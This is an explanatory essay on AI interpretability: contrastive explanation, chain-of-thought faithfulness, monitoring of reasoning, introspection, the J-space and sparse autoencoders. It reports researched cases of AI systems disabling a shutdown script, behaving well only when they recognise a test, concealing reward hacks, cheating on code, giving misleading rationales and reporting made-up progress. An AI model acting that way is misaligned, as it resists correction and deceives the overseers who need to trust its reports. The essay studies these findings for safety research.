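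Their objection does little to weaken contrastive explanation as understood by Lewis and Lipton, who required that the factor an explanation cites be a real cause of what happened. The questioner chooses the question, but the facts determine which answers are true. Khalifa, who defends the contrastive view, points out that van Fraassen and Lipton both championed it although they disagreed on another central issue, whether scientists may infer that the best explanation is true.

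### Three answers about one refused loan

Suppose a bank's program adds up points and approves a loan if the total is at least 50. This year it refuses Ana. Last year it approved the same request from her, but she did not take the loan. It has just approved her brother Ben, and it would approve Ana for a smaller amount.

| Case | Income | Time in job | Missed payments | Size of loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
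| Ana, this year | 65 | 5 | −20 | −20 | 30 |
| Ana, last year | 65 | 25 | −20 | −20 | 50 |
| Ben, this year | 65 | 5 | 0 | −20 | 50 |
| Ana, this year, smaller loan | 65 | 5 | −20 | 0 | 50 |

If Ana asks why the bank refused her this year when it approved her last year, the answer is that she has changed jobs. That doesn't explain why it refused her and not Ben, who also has a new job. It refused her because she has missed payments and he hasn't. If she asks why the bank will lend her a small sum but not a large one, the answer is the size of the loan. Her income contributes more points than anything else, so a list of the largest factors would put it first, but it doesn't explain any of these differences.

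All three answers are faithful to the program, and Ana can understand them without learning the bank's whole rule. Someone with access to the program can also check each answer by changing one entry and running the program again. Lipton thought that people compare one case with another, as Ana does with Ben, partly because they cannot compare a case with itself under different conditions, which they would prefer. Rerunning a computer program with different entries makes that comparison possible.

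The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this tradition into AI with a widely read survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which drew on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He reported that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they pick out one or two causes from a very large number. He criticised AI researchers for relying mostly on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. But he also reported that people are biased in which causes they pick, for example towards unusual ones. His findings are about which explanations people give and accept, so they do not establish that the selected causes are the ones that matter most.

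### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, lead author on the clock network study, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, he and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They acknowledged that, in a strictly technical sense, this meant giving up. They still consider the ambitious programme one bet among several. Barez and colleagues likewise list the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as two of six orientations in the field.

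One reason was their disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 studying, left errors that showed no sign of going away. Another was that AI systems had changed. A model that writes a long chain of thought, picks its words partly at random and uses outside tools is much harder to trace than one that produces a single word.

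In a footnote, the team suggests that a network has some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also help it perform well. They think interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible structure and has made little progress on the rest. They are willing to ignore the messy heuristics or put limits on their effects, even though this makes their understanding "inherently incomplete".

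Someone who settles for a partial explanation needs a way to tell whether it is any good. The team proposes that researchers choose a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, and then a task on current models that indicates progress towards it. When the aim is understanding, the task can be a prediction that could turn out false. For example, researchers might predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, or what the model will do once they remove a pattern from its activations. For exploratory work, the team recommends following one's curiosity for about two weeks before looking for such a test.

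Their study of a model that resisted shutdown shows how simple an explanation can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems and had been told that if it asked for the next problem, the computer would shut it down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model had two instructions it could not both follow and sometimes gave priority to the maths. When they added a sentence to the prompt making clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time.

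This answers the contrastive question of why the model disabled the script instead of allowing the shutdown, and it involved no analysis of weights or activations. The answer may not carry over to other models, since Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

In another project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a language model learns when further training turns it into one that reasons at length. They found that the original model and the reasoning model mostly predicted similar text. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step. When they supplied the "Wait", the original model could continue fairly well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but did not do so at the right points. To test this, they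 let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, but not all of it. The explanation is therefore incomplete, but it identifies much of what the extra training added.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the hope behind such work as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

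The change of course drew criticism. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work beforehand by its uses, and that researchers who must justify everything this way will miss the most important discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if interpretability must compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever performs best on those tasks, whether or not it produces understanding. The team concedes that part of the field should do undirected science. These critics may be right about how to divide the field's effort, but their arguments do not show that a partial explanation fails at the task researchers chose it for.

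### Studying models from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reached a harsher verdict seven months before the DeepMind announcement, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, in which many weak connections between parts produce behaviour that none of the parts has alone. Scientists rarely study such systems from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of individual neurons.

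They also doubt that a paragraph or so could explain a file of several terabytes. If it could, they suggest, someone could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. This is a reasonable argument against a one-paragraph account of everything a model does, but it is weaker against short accounts of particular behaviours. Even a whole network can sometimes be much larger than its method requires, as the clock network was.

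Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", pointing to more than a decade of techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one case from 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to handle a particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Nanda's team, which considers only the past few years, reports real but partial progress. They differ partly because Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the field by its aim of reverse-engineering whole systems, while Nanda's team gives it credit for smaller discoveries that proved useful.

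They recommend representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns spread across many units that correspond to something such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They report that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which they take to mean that the organisation of the whole matters more than the individual parts. Hendrycks and his colleagues have themselves used representation engineering to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge.

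One of their own arguments also applies to this alternative. They say any compressed account of a model loses the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these are often the dangerous ones. A pattern that stands for honesty is also a compressed account, so it may fit most conversations and fail in an unusual one. Their approach therefore needs the same kind of testing as the mechanistic explanations they criticise, though it may take less work to apply to a large model.

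### Explanations that satisfy and mislead

People readily accept selected causes, so an explanation can satisfy them without being true. Hendrycks and Hiscott give two examples. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, and they often highlight what a person would have looked at. But a 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. This erased what those layers had learned, so a map that stayed the same could not have been showing it. In the second example, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of BERT, an early language model, and found a compelling pattern. When they used a different collection of sentences, the pattern vanished and the unit responded to other kinds of sentences.

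Lewis wrote that telling people what they hope to hear has no merit at all, not even a small merit to set against its falsehood, so people's liking for such explanations is no defence of them. Nanda's team would add that researchers should judge an explanation by the predictions and interventions it supports. Both errors came to light this way, one through an intervention that randomised the layers and the other through testing a prediction on new sentences.

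Such tests can also mislead. In 2025 Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened a pattern in its activations associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This suggests that the model had been behaving well because it was being tested. Nanda's team notes that the pattern might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case weakening it could itself have caused the rise. They doubt that this happened, but the result alone does not rule it out. A test can also be too easy. In an example from Nanda's team, a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they should lie might get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

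Omissions are harder to catch than errors. Suppose the 65 points for income in Ana's case are really 85 points for income minus 20 for living in a certain district. Ben lives there too, and Ana already lived there last year. All three answers about her loan are still true, and each still passes its test. For instance, the program still approves her if someone enters her old job. Yet none of the answers includes the deduction, which lowers her score as much as her missed payments do. She would discover it only if she compared herself with an applicant from another district, or if someone changed the district in her application and ran the program again.

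Predictions and interventions can show that a selected explanation is true, but not that it selected the right thing. Whether it did depends on who chooses the comparison. A bank has an obvious reason to prefer comparisons that make it look fair, and even an honest investigator can only test the alternatives they think of.

### What the impossibility arguments get right

People who hold this view can accept much of what Yampolskiy, Rao, and Suzuki and Wang say about length. They agree that if an account of a large model is short enough to understand, it will probably leave out a good deal. Suzuki and Wang advise explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, which is close to what Nanda's team does.

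People who hold this view disagree with Yampolskiy's claim that an explanation that loses information is not accurate. By that standard, nobody has ever accurately explained a car crash, because every explanation of one leaves something out. "The bank refused Ana and not Ben because she had missed payments" omits most of the bank's rule, but it is still true. Rao's theorem does not show otherwise, because it applies only to explanations that give an output for every input. The sentence about Ana and Ben gives no output for other applicants, so it cannot be wrong about them.

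This defence works best for questions about past events. Ana knows what the bank decided and can say what she wants to compare it with. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the model will do on untried inputs, and the company cannot list all the alternatives worth asking about. For that purpose, the long tail of messy heuristics may matter a great deal. Ignoring them is safe only if they will not cause serious harm on some future input. Putting a limit on their effects would be better, but this is already difficult in the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, where the shorter proofs had to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts could do.

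## Whether the limits of human self-explanation apply to machines

A company that wants to know what its model will do on untried inputs could start by asking the model how it works. The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs showed that people are often confident and wrong when they answer such questions about themselves. Language models might be wrong for a different reason, because they learn how to talk about thinking from text that people wrote about people.

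### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known example of a model misdescribing itself comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, added 36 and 59. The paper used circuit tracing, which follows how features inside the model influence one another as it processes a single input.

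The model used two paths at once. On the approximate path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" combined into a feature for sums around 92. The exact path handled only the last digits. One of its features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely, like an entry in a memorised table. Neither path is enough alone, since 94 is also near 92 and 45 also ends in 5. Together they identify 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5.

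When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives 95, but the researchers found a different one in the model.

Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, Claude gave the explanation that anyone would expect. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying digits but none of what happens inside the model. It could therefore learn from the text how people explain addition, but it had to develop its own method of adding during training.

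The model may also have treated the question as a request for a method a person could follow, in which case its answer was helpful but did not describe its own processing. Its explanation also came after the fact, which Ericsson and Simon saw as a weakness when people are asked for their reasons. A chain of thought partly avoids this problem because it comes before the answer.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

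One way to test a chain of thought is to change it and check whether the answer changes. Researchers did this in early experiments on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer with half of its reasoning removed, it probably did not need that half. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this and later work, describes faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

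Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a design closer to Nisbett and Wilson's in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. Of the six kinds of hint, one was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was the answer itself, placed in data attached to the question. Among the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to, they counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

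They also trained a model on tasks where a simple trick earned the reward without solving the problem. The model learned to use the trick on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned the trick less than 2% of the time.

The test with hints is stronger than the stocking study in one respect, because researchers can put the same question to the same model with and without the hint and see which individual answers change. Chen and colleagues still had to allow for answers that changed by chance.

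A chain of thought that leaves out the professor's opinion is incomplete, but it is false only if it presents some other reason as the deciding one. Planted hints are also artificial, and a model may respond to them differently than to its usual influences.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without planting hints. One of its tests uses pairs of yes-or-no questions that should have opposite answers, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models give the same answer to both questions but justify it differently each time, so something other than the arguments presumably produced the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests, but even they were not entirely faithful.

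Other researchers had found the same improvement with planted hints. *Lie to Me* reports that three reasoning models in their experiment, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. However, the experiment used only one kind of hint, which tested whether the model would go along with a user's opinion.

### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

This improvement has not continued in all of the most capable models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which an observer can work out what a model is doing from its chain of thought and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the drop partly to Astra being less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

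OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which one model monitors another. Astra works on a task, and the monitor then has to answer a question about Astra's behaviour. The monitor receives only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of these. Some questions are about whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. Others are about which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether its output has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task.

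The monitor that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Most of the decline came from chains of thought that were shorter and left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly so, which means the model had hardly described its processing at all, rather than describing it wrongly.

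In two sets of tasks, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but in its chain of thought Astra gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This is much closer to what the shoppers did when they praised the quality of identical stockings. In another set, Astra often described a way of cheating on a coding task as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting around a restriction. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment.

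However, the monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its chains of thought revealed less about the opinion's influence. Here the final answers revealed more than the reasoning did, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

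Astra's written reasoning is probably shorter because the model needs it less. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, it could do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggested that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. In this respect, Astra resembles the experts the Dreyfus brothers described, who no longer go through the steps that beginners follow. A chain of thought can show only what a model writes down, and a more capable model may need to write less.

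Astra also has a looped design, which runs activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. The experts were not necessarily claiming that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. OpenAI is still investigating a related change, Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought, but is quite confident that changes in design do not explain it.

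### Noticing a planted concept

These tests mostly measure how models fail to report what influenced them. To find out whether models have any self-knowledge, researchers need a true report that the model could not have produced by guessing or by inferring it from the question.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first released by Anthropic in October 2025) describes such a test. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that a concept, such as the ocean, produces in a model. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in it and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials he added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered, and in others he added nothing. The text of the conversation was the same either way, so the model could not tell from the text whether he had added the pattern.

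Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that, at the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept on about 20% of trials, and that less capable models did much worse. When Lindsey planted nothing, the Claude models almost never claimed to notice anything. This low rate of false alarms makes the 20% meaningful, because a model that claimed to detect a thought in a fifth of all trials, with or without a planted concept, would only be guessing.

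In the successful trials, the models reported that something was there before they had written anything about the planted concept. This order matters too, because a model that had already written about waves could infer from its own words that the concept of the ocean had been planted, just as an onlooker could. Lindsey considers this early detection more interesting than the models' ability to name the concept.

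Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as though the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations before that point, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and might make up a reason for it. The model seems to check the word against a trace of its earlier activity. This is a form of self-knowledge that Johansson's participants often failed to use when they received the wrong photograph, but it can also lead to confabulation when somebody has tampered with the trace.

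VentureBeat emphasised the failures. The models often added details about their experience that nobody could verify, and Lindsey described the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang and colleagues, confirmed the main result, finding moderate detection rates and no false alarms across many different prompts. Lindsey was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent check. The ability was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant that its later training had taught it to be, which suggests that this training largely brings out the ability. Large open models from other developers also show the effect, but they can often detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and come sooner than the correct ones.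 Similarly, a person who feels that something is wrong may invent an explanation for the feeling.

The experiments show that a model's statements about itself can depend on what is happening inside it, so they are not always imitations of how people talk. But a model that can detect a planted concept, such as the ocean, may still be unable to explain why it refused someone a loan. The experiments also don't show that a model can report facts about itself that outsiders can't discover, as the privileged access hypothesis suggests it might. Lindsey could score the model's answers only because he already knew which concepts he had planted.

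### Finding what a model is ready to say

If a model can report some of its internal states but not others, researchers might be able to tell the two kinds apart. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) attempted this at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that a person is unaware of, and a person is conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read.

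The researchers first looked for internal patterns that make the model likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer they calculated

scores = W · J · h

leaving out a step that only adjusts the scale.

- h is the list of numbers that the model holds at that layer for one position in the text.
- J is a table that shows how a small change to each number in h alters the numbers in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 texts.
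- W is the table that the model itself uses to turn the final numbers into a score for each possible next token.

The words with the highest scores are those that the pattern h would, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to output. The scores are averaged because a small change may affect a word for reasons peculiar to a single text. For example, a pattern might lead to "Paris" only because the sentence was already about to end with that word. If a pattern makes "Paris" more likely across many texts, it probably represents Paris.

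The method, called the Jacobian lens, gives one pattern for each token in the model's vocabulary. Only about 25 of these patterns are strongly active at any one time. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that such small combinations of patterns can produce. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

To test it, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model named rugby. This is not very surprising, since they had chosen the patterns for their effect on words. So they also took a concept's full pattern, found without the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59%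 of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

The patterns also affected the model's reasoning. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time across 50 questions of this kind.

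### The processing that stays outside

Some of the model's abilities hardly depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage with various tasks and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | The model says French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo replaces Gabriel García Márquez |
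| Continue the passage | The model keeps writing fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the Spanish | The model still says yes |

The model therefore uses information about the language to guide its writing, but that information does not determine what it says about the language. Line lengths are an even clearer case. When a model continues a text with lines of roughly equal length, it has to track the number of characters to start new lines in the right places. This count does not appear in the J-space while the model is writing, but it does appear if someone asks for it. Swapping it changes the number the model reports from 46 to 65, but the same swap does not affect where the model breaks the lines.

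The researchers also suppressed the most active J-space patterns. The model could still write fluently, classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. But it almost completely lost the ability to answer questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Its maths suffered much less when it could write down its working, presumably because the J-space then didn't have to hold it.

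The J-space may help explain the confabulated account of the addition. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 appeared one after another in the J-space of Claude Opus 4.5. Swaps of small number words in other tasks often failed. The lens may only represent these words badly, but the model may also calculate with small numbers outside the J-space. In that case, a model might be able to report the results of its steps but not how it carried out each one. This is a conjecture, partly because the study of 36 + 59 used a different model.

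### A machine counterpart to the subconscious

The study supports Clune's comparison in a functional sense. A language model counts characters without being able to report the count, much as people recognise faces without being able to say how. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of workspace theory, accept much of this parallel in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and call the finding a landmark.

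The character-counting example does not support Clune's strongest word, "inscrutable". Researchers have found the model's character count and can see the model using it, so outsiders have already partly explained the best example so far of something subconscious in a machine. The boundary between what is subconscious and what is not can also shift. Asking the model about the count is enough to bring it into the J-space, whereas people cannot become aware of how they recognise faces just by being asked.

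Investigators can also use the J-space to tell whether a model left something out of its explanation or was unable to report it, a distinction that is hard to make in people. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results. Its J-space contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", but its answer ignored the results and reported made-up research progress. The suspicion was represented in a form that the model could have put into words, but the answer didn't mention it. This differs from being unable to report the number of characters in a line. Johansson had to rely on interviews to tell silence from ignorance, whereas the investigators here could inspect the J-space.

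There are several reasons to be cautious about the study. Anthropic invited the expert comments on it, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experts included Dehaene and Naccache, who had some influence on the work and whose questions led the researchers to add analyses. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and more or less completely, and Dehaene and Naccache found that the first draft had not shown this for the J-space. The later analyses show that the model does settle on one reading of an ambiguous input fairly abruptly. However, brains keep a thought active through loops of connections, and a standard transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache also suspect that models, like people, misreport how they reach their results, but they think this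 has not yet been documented well enough.

The lens is also crude, as Gurnee and colleagues admit. It can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It gives a list such as "spider, legs, eight" without showing how the items are related, and some of its lists make no sense. In roughly the first third of the layers it finds almost nothing, perhaps because it doesn't work well there. Some content that seems to be outside the model's workspace may therefore be inside it but missed by the lens.

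The word "automatic" is also a problem. The researchers cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, and they suggest that one could define automatic processing as processing that does not. The claim that automatic processing takes place outside the J-space would then be true by definition. The experiments show only that specific tasks, such as continuing a Spanish text, do not need the J-space.

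None of this shows whether the model experiences anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, whose author reproduced a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not establish whether Claude has subjective experiences. Whether outsiders can explain a model's behaviour does not depend on whether it has experiences.

### What full access is worth

Researchers can swap a language model's representation of Spanish for one of French and ask the same question again, as often as they like. They cannot do this with a human brain, and Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping contents in this way "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Although a model's poor self-knowledge limits what researchers can learn by asking it, they can still study it by other means. Anthropic gives this as its reason for looking inside Claude, noting that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their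 own brains work.

However, only people with access to the weights have this advantage. The safety organisation Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before its release, and could see its chain of thought on two of them. According to OpenAI, Apollo had no access to the chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank's customer or an outside researcher may be no more able to inspect the inside of a commercial model than another person's brain.

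Complete access to a system may not be enough to explain it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a computer chip that powered the Apple I and that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording worked with a simulation of the chip, so they could record every transistor and carry out any experiment they wanted. They treated three games that ran on the chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour.

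In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Some removals made no difference, some stopped every game and some stopped only one. Each transistor does a tiny job, such as helping to add two digits, and one game may depend on a job that the others can do without. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might therefore wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. These methods produced interesting-looking results but did not show how the chip processes information.

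Some interpretability research is open to the same criticism. If removing part of a model worsens its performance on a task, this shows that the task depends on that part, but not what the part does. The experiments of Gurnee and colleagues often go further, because they predict a specific new result. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to separate questions. Nobody could make a chip play Pitfall instead of Donkey Kong by swapping two transistors. But the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They understood something about how the model uses these concepts, but often not enough to predict what it would do.

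The chip can be explained, despite Jonas and Kording's result. Jonas told Science News in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that "we understand it on every level". Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods fall short when researchers use them naively, and they recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Interpretability researchers can follow this advice more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can build small networks with known mechanisms and check whether their methods find those mechanisms.

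But engineers who understand the 6502 chip can rely on its modular design, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form larger units that add or store numbers. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of this kind, and the same is true of a large trained network such as a language model. Training rewards a network for its outputs and not for keeping its parts separate, so investigators with access to every number in it may still find no set of modules that would let them understand it one piece at a time.

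## How much of a large model's computation current methods account for

Language models don't come with ready-made modules, so researchers have to find their own units for describing them. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. The reconstruction is never exact, and the size of its error is one measure of how much an explanation built from those features leaves out.

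### Rewriting activity as features

Let x be the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. The autoencoder has a dictionary of patterns, one per feature, and usually many more patterns than there are numbers in x. It works in two steps:

1. It gives every feature a score by multiplying the numbers in x by that feature's weights and adding up the products. It then sets most of the scores to 0, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the highest ones.
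2. It multiplies the pattern of each remaining feature by its score and adds up the results. The sum is the reconstruction of x.

The reconstruction error is whatever is left over:

error = x − reconstruction

Training adjusts the weights and patterns to make the error small while keeping few features active. Researchers don't specify the autoencoder's features in advance, so they work out afterwards what a feature seems to stand for, mainly by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly.

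Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, (4, 3), and the dictionary had three patterns: (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for food and (0.6, 0.8) for French cheese. If the autoencoder uses the patterns as weights, the scores are 4, 3 and 4.8. If it may keep only one feature, it keeps French cheese, which has the highest score, and the reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The error is (1.12, −0.84). The squares of these two numbers add up to 1.96, against 25 for the original activity, so about 8% is missing. Two features would remove the error, since 4 × France plus 3 × food gives exactly (4, 3), but a reader would then have two features to consider.

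*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied autoencoders for open models from Google and Meta. Each list of a model's internal activations had fewer than 5,000 numbers, and a typical autoencoder described it with about 60 active features from a dictionary of 16,000 or more.

Researchers can test how much the error matters by replacing the real activity with the reconstruction and letting the model continue from there. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That figure is now old and describes one autoencoder at one place in the model, but it shows how much a fairly small error can harm the model's predictions.

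### From features to a graph for one prompt

An autoencoder describes the activity at one place in a model but doesn't explain how the model got from one layer to the next. To study that, researchers use a related network called a transcoder, which takes the input to a block of ordinary units and predicts the block's output, again using a few active features. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which accompanies a set of such tools from Google DeepMind, if the attention heads are held fixed, one transcoder feature affects another through a simple multiplication, which is easy to trace.

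Circuit tracing, the method that revealed how Claude added 36 and 59, makes use of this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe these steps:

1. Train a large transcoder to imitate all the model's blocks of ordinary units. Each of its features reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of the blocks at that layer and every later one.
2. Put the features in place of the blocks and keep the attention heads. This gives the replacement model.
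3. Choose a prompt, record where each attention head looks when the original model processes it, and hold that fixed. At every layer, add the difference between the real output of the block and the transcoder's version.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activation times the weight between the two. An activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 give an arrow of strength 3, and the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
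5. Remove the weakest parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.
6. Suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the third step, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the chosen prompt, because the corrections are different for every input. In the graph, the corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones.

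One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying that word's first letter in the right position. These in turn lead to a feature for saying "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph does not explain.

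### What share of the computation the graphs cover

The hardest test runs the replacement model on its own, without the corrections. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small, 18-layer language model had 10 million features. The replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original model on about 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. Because one mistake at any step can spoil the output, the 50% figure does not mean that the features capture half of the computation.

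Barez and colleagues still cite the 50% figure in their 2026 survey, but warn that it comes from a small model and short texts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights. But its test sets had only 50 prompts each, drawn from the tasks under study, and a replacement model can easily match the original when the prompt leaves little doubt about the next token. The two figures are therefore poor evidence of a trend.

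Researchers have also tried this on an image generator. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 blocks of ordinary units in FLUX.1 with transcoders, without any corrections, and compared the images on 512 prompts. The new images were not identical to the originals but were qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, although a picture can look much the same despite many small errors that would change a word in a text.

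Another measure is the error in a transcoder's reconstruction of each block's output. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had an average error of about 11.5% and used 88 features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, a transcoder with three times as many features had an error of 21.7% and used 235 per token. Haiku was therefore harder to reproduce accurately, and the larger number of features used per token also made it harder to interpret.

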